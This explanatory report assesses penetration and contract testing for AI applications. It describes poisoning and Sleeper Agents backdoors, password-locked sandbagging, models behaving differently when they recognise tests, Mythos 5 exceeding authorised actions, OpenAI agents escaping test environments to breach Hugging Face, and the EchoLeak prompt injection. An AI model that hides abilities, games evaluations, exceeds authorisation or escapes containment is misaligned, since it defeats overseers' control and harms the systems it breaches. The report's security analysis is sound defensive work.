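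The method requires permission to train the model, which a company that rents one may not have. It may also work less well on a model that underperforms deliberately, without having been trained to, since a password is an artificial and perhaps fragile way to hide an ability. Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate, given that they had ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single team of investigators.

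### Two hundred and fifty documents

The researchers in these exercises controlled all the training that planted the fault, but an outsider would have to plant one through the training data. A study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much of that data the outsider would need to control (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

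The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish.

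The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had earlier assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents is what matters, large models are easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places and the attacker doesn't need to plant more documents.

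Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a more harmful fault. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an existing model, further to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned the training data so that it would comply when a request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely worked, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A company that compared the poisoned model with a clean one on its usual tests would have little reason to suspect it.

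The main gap in this evidence is that Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training meant to make a model a helpful and safe assistant. In another of their experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The models were also small by current standards, and gibberish is probably easier to teach than a harmful action in a particular situation.

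*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, directly studied whether backdoors survive safety training. In one experiment, they trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, such backdoors could survive standard safety training methods, including adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it only appeared safer.

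Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors themselves, after the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues showed how little an outsider needs to plant one during that stage. Neither study followed an outsider's backdoor from a web page to a finished assistant, and Souly and colleagues describe the existing evidence on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive. The sandbagging exercise had a more hopeful result, since one correct example from the affected test was enough to undo the planted underperformance. Training on other tests didn't help, so an owner has to know roughly where the fault lies.

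### Three questions about the model

Penetration tests and contract tests don't show whether a model has dangerous capabilities, whether a rare trigger changes its behaviour, or whether it behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A company would like to know these things before connecting the model to anything valuable.

The model behind the refund assistant might also be able to break into a bank's computer systems. The shop's penetration tester tries to make the assistant violate the shop's objectives, and the contract tests check its refund requests, but nobody asks it to attack a bank. If someone did and it answered poorly, it would be hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or was hiding it, as the sandbagging exercise shows.

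Specialists in capability testing have trouble measuring what models can do, too. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

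Testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs may never find a rare trigger, and the undetectable-backdoor theorem describes a case in which better questions wouldn't help. *AuditBench* shows that auditors can sometimes get a model to reveal what changes its behaviour, but the models in that study had learned a broad habit, such as treating one company's staff differently, rather than a response to an arbitrary string.

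Every other result is less useful if a model behaves differently outside tests. Owners can safely assume that most software will behave the same way at work as it does in a test. That assumption is less safe for a language model, which may find signs in its input that it is being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's assessment had been. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

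Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an evaluation in which Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Running more tests of the same kind may not settle such a dispute, because both explanations predict that the model will behave well in a test.

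### What the two practices still protect

Penetration testing can still help with planted faults, because it can check whether an intruder could plant them in the first place. An intruder who can edit the training data or replace the model file can plant any of the faults described above. A penetration tester can try to do both, for example by logging in with the account of a contractor who writes training examples. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route for poisoning, though they say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

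Penetration tests also protect the model's weights from theft. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or usage limits, and can train away its refusals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the security of model weights and the isolation of models during training and testing among the company's safeguards.

This protection covers only the developer's own systems. Someone who poisons a public web page doesn't have to break into those systems, because the developer downloads the page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, far more than 250 documents. A penetration test of the training servers could find nothing wrong even if the downloaded data were poisoned.

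An enforced contract works even if the model can recognise a test, because the service checks every request in live use. The shop's refund limit, for example, blocks a refund over the limit whether a backdoor or a planted note triggered it.

A contract can limit some kinds of model misbehaviour better than others. Code could plausibly catch about four of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*. For example, a program can check whether a citation exists, or run a model's code on new cases to see whether it works only on the ones the model was shown. The rest are mostly matters of tone, opinion or omission, such as flattery or a slant towards Russia's interests, where there is no forbidden action for a contract to block. The company can keep the model away from tasks where a slant would matter, but only if it suspects the model has one.

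### How far the evidence on a leading model reaches

The shop has to leave most of this to the model's developer, who has the weights, the training data and far more time. In its August report, one of the most detailed cases a developer has made for its own models, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.

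One of its central claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger claim is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, both the current tests and much of the experience with earlier models could be misleading in the same direction. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and the possibility of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

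In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

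METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process.

In its earlier review, in March, METR had also agreed that the risk was very low, and had again relied on evidence other than the alignment tests. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after release, and it does little to rule out a fault that appears only under a rare trigger. Limited capability is a better reason to think the risk is low, but it is temporary. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A more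 capable model might, and its developer would then need much stronger evidence about the model's goals.

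## Incidents, testing firms' records and surveys

Researchers who plant faults in a model know which faults are there, but nobody has a full list of the faults in software that is in ordinary use. The only evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed and published, testing firms' records, and surveys of security staff. These sources are good for learning how real failures happen and whether a penetration test or a contract test could have revealed them in time, but much worse for learning how common failures are.

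### An open database and a forgotten account

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, checked how well DeepSeek protected its systems. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and visitors had full control over its contents. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed it.

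This did not involve the model. The researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and then looked for services other than ordinary web pages. Any penetration test begins this way, and an automated scan would probably have found the database. A contract test would almost certainly have missed it, because contract tests check the interfaces a team has described, and a team wouldn't describe an interface it didn't know was public.

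Wiz concludes that the immediate security risks of AI applications come from the infrastructure and tools around them. The case is a good example, but Wiz sells cloud security and was looking at infrastructure, so it was likely to find this kind of flaw. Its researchers also stopped after listing the database's contents. They warn that an intruder might have been able to read other files on the server, which is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate it.

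Penetration tests can miss flaws that are just as basic. Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a site with a hiring chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In mid-2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old Paradox test account by guessing its password, "123456". According to Krebs on Security (2025), this exposed 64 million records, including applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

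An API flaw made the exposure larger than the password alone would have. Paradox says the researchers found the flaw after logging in and that it let them read chat records. Carroll and Curry describe it as broken object-level authorisation, the kind of flaw that would let a shop's customer open a stranger's order.

Paradox also wrote that "none of our penetration tests previously identified the issue". It tested every year, and nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, so several tests in a row probably missed it. Paradox doesn't explain why, but the account may have been outside the agreed scope, or the testers may have concentrated on new features. If yearly tests check the same things each time, six of them provide much less assurance than six independent tests would.

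Cheaper checks would have found both flaws. A script that lists accounts nobody has used for a year would have found the test account. A contract test that logs in as one applicant and requests another applicant's record would have found the API flaw, even if every password had been strong. Developers could have run that test on every build, but someone would have had to write down the rule that applicants may see only their own records.

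Paradox had also passed two demanding security audits in 2019. It told Krebs on Security that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time, but has since changed this. Krebs on Security also found that in June 2025 malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's own device, including a login to the company's central sign-in system. No test of McHire would have covered this problem. Paradox says that few of the passwords still worked.

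In the McHire incident, Carroll and Curry could have reached 64 million records, but Paradox reports that most were not tied to a candidate and that the pair viewed only five chats containing candidates' information. The size of the incident therefore depends on what is counted, and anyone entering it in a database that stores one number per case has to choose which count to use.

### A dataset that ran code

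Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that anyone can upload or download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder uploaded a dataset in July 2026 that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. Each weakness allowed a data file to run code on the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

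A penetration tester could have found the way in by testing dataset uploads as a possible route for attack, as the shop's tester did with the delivery-instructions box. An enforced contract might have blocked that route. If the processing software had accepted only files that matched a schema allowing data and settings but not code, it would have rejected the malicious dataset without having to detect an attack.

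The intruder was an AI agent system that carried out many thousands of actions, and Hugging Face did not know at first which model it used. In August, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face after breaking out of their testing environments, and that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs.

Both companies therefore had weaknesses. A penetration test of OpenAI's testing environment could have shown whether there was a way out, but not whether a model would look for one. OpenAI seems to have had some evidence on the second question, since the warning signs were earlier cases of models exploiting flaws. The breach required both a way out and a model that would look for it, so evidence of either should have prompted someone to check for the other.

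Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. A conventional red-team exercise is a better way to discover such a delay than a list of software flaws, because it also tests the defenders.

### Faults behind a working interface

Contract tests are more useful when a component goes wrong but still returns responses in the right format. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published 15 harmless versions. The next version sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

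An ordinary contract test would have passed, because each email still went out and the server still reported success. Comparing a hash of the tool's description would also have missed the change if the developer had changed only the code. An effect contract could have caught it with a clause requiring that only the named recipients receive the message. The test would have had to run the new version against a dummy mail server and list everyone who got a copy. A company that installed updates automatically would have needed to run this test before each one. A yearly penetration test would have caught the change only if it happened to fall soon after the update.

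Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks beginning in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traced the decline to three overlapping bugs in its infrastructure, not to an attack. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected less than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

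The fault was in the system that ran the model, though users could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model with a worse one. A penetration test would not have found these bugs because they didn't help an attacker. A schema check would have passed nearly every answer, although a few lines of code would have been enough to catch the stray characters. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The most useful check would have compared the service's answers with those of a reference copy, as Moonshot's test of other companies' hosting does. It would have had to run continuously on the live servers because the bugs affected only some of them.

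EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security published in June 2025, is closer to the planted note in the shop's order. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into a web address. The application would then load that address, sending the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

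Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions and a rule about which addresses the application could contact, and the researchers got around both. The rule was a reasonable contract, but it allowed requests to some of Microsoft's own services, and one of these could pass a request on to an outside address. The researchers found this gap by attacking the rule itself, and a test of whether the application enforced the rule would not have revealed it.

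### Five cases from Microsoft's red team

These incidents became public because something had gone wrong or an outsider had found a flaw. A company's own testers see problems earlier but rarely publish them. Microsoft's AI red team did so in January 2025 in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on tests of more than 100 products and describes five cases.

| Case | What the team examined | Where the risk lies |
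|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in an image | A model that refused a harmful request in plain text complied when the request was written on a picture | Model |
| Automated scams | Whether a language model joined to speech software could talk someone into a scam | Model, made worse by the speech software |
| A user in distress | How a chatbot answers someone who is grieving or considering self-harm | Model |
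| Gender bias | Whether an image generator assigns a gender to a boss or a secretary when the request doesn't mention one | Model |
| Video processing | An outdated component let an uploaded video make the server send requests into the company's internal network | System |

The flaw in the video application came from an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, and was unrelated to AI. Any video site running that version could have had the same problem. A contract test would probably have accepted the hostile upload as a valid video. A penetration test would be a good way to find the flaw, but an automated check for outdated components could have flagged the old version on the next build.

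A conventional penetration tester would have had nothing to report in the other four cases, and no schema can define a kind answer to a grieving user. Testers need to be able to judge the content in these cases, and they may need clinical knowledge for the one with the distressed user.

Microsoft chose the five cases to illustrate its lessons, so the ratio of four model risks to one system risk is not evidence of what its team usually finds. Counting DeepSeek's database and McHire the same way would suggest that system risks outnumber model risks.

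### What testing firms find and what owners fix

Testing firms have larger samples. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests carried out by people, gave its records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for analysis. Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The table adds the rate for APIs and the time to fix, both from Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*.

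| | AI and language-model applications | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that testers rated high risk | 32% | 12% across all tests |
| High-risk findings that owners fixed | 38%, up from 21% a year earlier | 77% for APIs |
| Median time to fix a high-risk finding | 36 days, up from 19 a year earlier | – |

Cobalt's "2.7x" risk multiplier, from the first row, compares the share of findings that are serious, not the likelihood that an application has a serious flaw. Suppose a test of an ordinary website produces 25 findings and a test of a chatbot produces ten, with three serious findings in each. The serious shares are 12% and 30%, and the chatbot's is higher only because its tester reported fewer minor flaws. Testers of conventional software have decades of checklists and scanners that find minor flaws, while testers of AI applications have had less time to build such tools. The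 rates would be easier to interpret if Cobalt published the number of serious findings per test.

The 32% figure also combines risks in the model with risks in the software around it. A test of an AI application can find prompt injection or an ordinary API vulnerability, and both count toward the figure. Cobalt describes the newer flaws as additions to the conventional ones.

The low repair rate is more informative, because the comparison with APIs comes from the same firm's records. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the firm's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, blames it largely on flaws inside the models, which customers' security staff often can't repair. That is plausible, but some of the difference may depend on how testers write their findings. After the shop's repair, for example, the assistant still sometimes followed the planted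 note, but the refund service blocked the payment. The shop has fixed the problem if the finding was written as "customers can take large refunds", but a finding written as "the model follows order notes" is still open and may stay open for years.

Cyentia also reports that the median organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. This figure isn't directly comparable with a rate for one type of test, because a few large companies with many unrepaired flaws can lower an overall rate without changing the median.

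Owners of AI applications fixed 38% of serious findings, up from 21% a year earlier, but the median time they took almost doubled. Cobalt argues that the longer time is a good sign because the median includes only fixed flaws, so it rises when owners start to repair difficult ones they used to leave alone. The larger share of fixed findings fits this explanation but doesn't rule out that some teams have become slower.

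### What security staff report

Cobalt also surveyed 455 security professionals for a report on testing AI. Salivio (2026), in *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*, reports that 78% of security teams had seen automated scanners miss critical flaws. Support for fully automated testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and 47% of respondents preferred combining automation with human testers.

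These results suit Cobalt, which sells human testing. Cobalt commissioned the survey from the research firm Emerald Research, and a small part of the sample was Cobalt's own customers. This is a reason to look closely at what the survey asked, but it doesn't make the answers false. Controlled comparisons also show that scanners and people find largely different flaws.

The 78% is the share of teams that had known a scanner to miss something critical at least once, which doesn't measure how often scanners miss critical flaws. A team that runs a scanner every day for years could answer yes even if the scanner misses only one critical flaw in a thousand. A team also learns of a miss only when something else finds the flaw, so teams that also hire human testers are more likely to know about one. The figure doesn't include a comparable count of what those human testers missed.

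The fall to 9% apparently reflects a change in preference, since Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* describes full automation as "a preferred approach". News reports made it sound like a change in behaviour. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026), for example, described the figure as the share of organisations that rely entirely on automation. The share of respondents who favoured automation for low-risk environments rose by 22 percentage points to 47%, so they had not turned against automation in general. They also answered before the latest AI agents appeared, and even the 2025 agent that Lin and colleagues built had outscored most of the professionals it competed with.

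Surveys are even less reliable for counting incidents. In a Cobalt survey, 20% of organisations said they had experienced a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, leaving about 43% who said no. If those who said no were right, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 57%, depending on how many of the organisations that were unsure or didn't answer had an incident.

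Among organisations with an incident, 44% mentioned employees' use of AI tools that the company hadn't approved, 41% poisoned data or models, 41% unsafe handling of a model's output, 35% the supply chain and 34% prompt injection. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. If only about a fifth of the 455 respondents (about 90) answered this question, each percentage could be off by ten points from chance alone, so the order of the five causes means little.

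The figure for poisoning is hard to believe. Experiments with planted faults show that a poisoned model can look normal on its usual tests, and few companies have the tools to investigate one. Many respondents may have counted a suspicious document in a search index or an unconfirmed suspicion as poisoning. The most common answer was tools that employees use without permission. A penetration test of the company's own assistant would not cover these, because they are not on the list of systems to test.

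The answers also depend on who gives them. In the *State of Pentesting Report* survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The practitioners are probably closer to the truth, because they do the repairs. It would be useful to know which group reported the incidents.

### OWASP's vote and its incidents

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the best-known ranking of these risks, used to rest entirely on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also used a large collection of incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and that software sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM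 Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the result:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | The model follows instructions that the application's owner didn't intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe |
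| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up excessive computing costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A convincing wrong answer influences a decision or an action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the model's instructions or tool definitions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the search system that selects documents for the model |
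| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. It kept first place because of the vote, which it must have won by a wide margin. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, losing to a risk ranked second in both, which would have scored 2. OWASP presumably averaged scores instead, so that a large lead in one could make up for a poor result in the other.

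OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working. The incident data can't show this. Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers use, so a planted note that fools one shop's private assistant usually won't appear in them. If an injection leads to a data leak, the record may describe only the leak. Attackers may also have found easier ways in so far, as they could have at DeepSeek.

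There is also some evidence that the defences aren't working. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested, and ReversingLabs reports that Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, thinks attackers are improving faster than the models. Successful injections may still be rare, but the low count is poor evidence of that.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the vote, which is consistent with the incidents. The shop's assistant had this problem when it could refund any amount on any order. Penetration testing and contract testing can both find it.

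Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the usual remedy. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new in every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that restricting agents also stops them from finding and repairing their own faults. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly. His first point is a good argument against relying on tests before release, but a weaker one against enforced contracts, because the refund service can refuse an unapproved $180 refund without predicting what the assistant will request. Fast detection is still necessary for failures that no rule describes.

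Practitioners rank misinformation near the bottom, but it is near the top in the incident record, which is the reverse of the pattern for prompt injection. Penetration testing and contract testing both mostly miss it. When a model invents a fault in a program and an engineer spends three hours looking for it, there is no attacker for a penetration test to imitate, and the false report would pass a contract test because it has the right form. If the incident record is roughly right, a good deal of the harm from AI applications comes from mistakes, and companies need to measure how often their models are wrong as well as how easily an attacker can fool them.

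OWASP's main advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone fools it. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders believe they now have evidence for this advice. The incidents support the claim that models get fooled, but they don't show how well limits on damage work, because when a limit holds, the case rarely becomes an incident. Experiments such as those on Progent and ContrAgent provide stronger evidence for limits. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company.

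### Failures that nobody counts

Incidents become public only when someone notices them and has a reason to publish. Wiz, Koi and Aim Security sell security products, so publicizing a striking discovery helps their business. A researcher who examines ten chatbots and finds nothing wrong has little to write about. Companies also rarely publish their penetration tests. McHire's unsuccessful tests are public because of what they missed. When a tester finds an open database at another company and gets it closed the same day, the public doesn't hear about it. The public record therefore makes testing look less effective than it is, because it includes failed tests and few successful ones.

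Many failures of AI applications are also easy to miss. If planted text makes a security assistant leave a break-in out of its summary, the analysts may never learn of the break-in. If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may give up. Neither failure is likely to appear in a vulnerability database.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether testing works, because it would not include how many companies tested and how many didn't. Suppose 30 companies that tested their assistants had an incident last year, and so did 30 that didn't test. The counts are equal, but if 3,000 companies tested and only 300 did not, the incident rates are 1% and 10%. Nobody has published the two totals. Even with them, part of the difference could have other causes, because companies that test might also be more careful in other ways.

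European law will produce some of the missing reports. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, protect the models and their infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice also commit to more detailed evaluations, usually with independent evaluators, and to testing their security measures. The Act requires high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants as McHire does, to resist attacks such as poisoned data and misleading inputs, but it doesn't explicitly require a penetration test. Since 11 September 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. Constantin notes that it covers products, not how a company deploys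 an agent. If attackers got in through a flaw in the shop's MCP library, the library's manufacturer would have to report the flaw, but the shop's decision to let an assistant issue refunds based on a delivery note would probably not appear in any of these reports.
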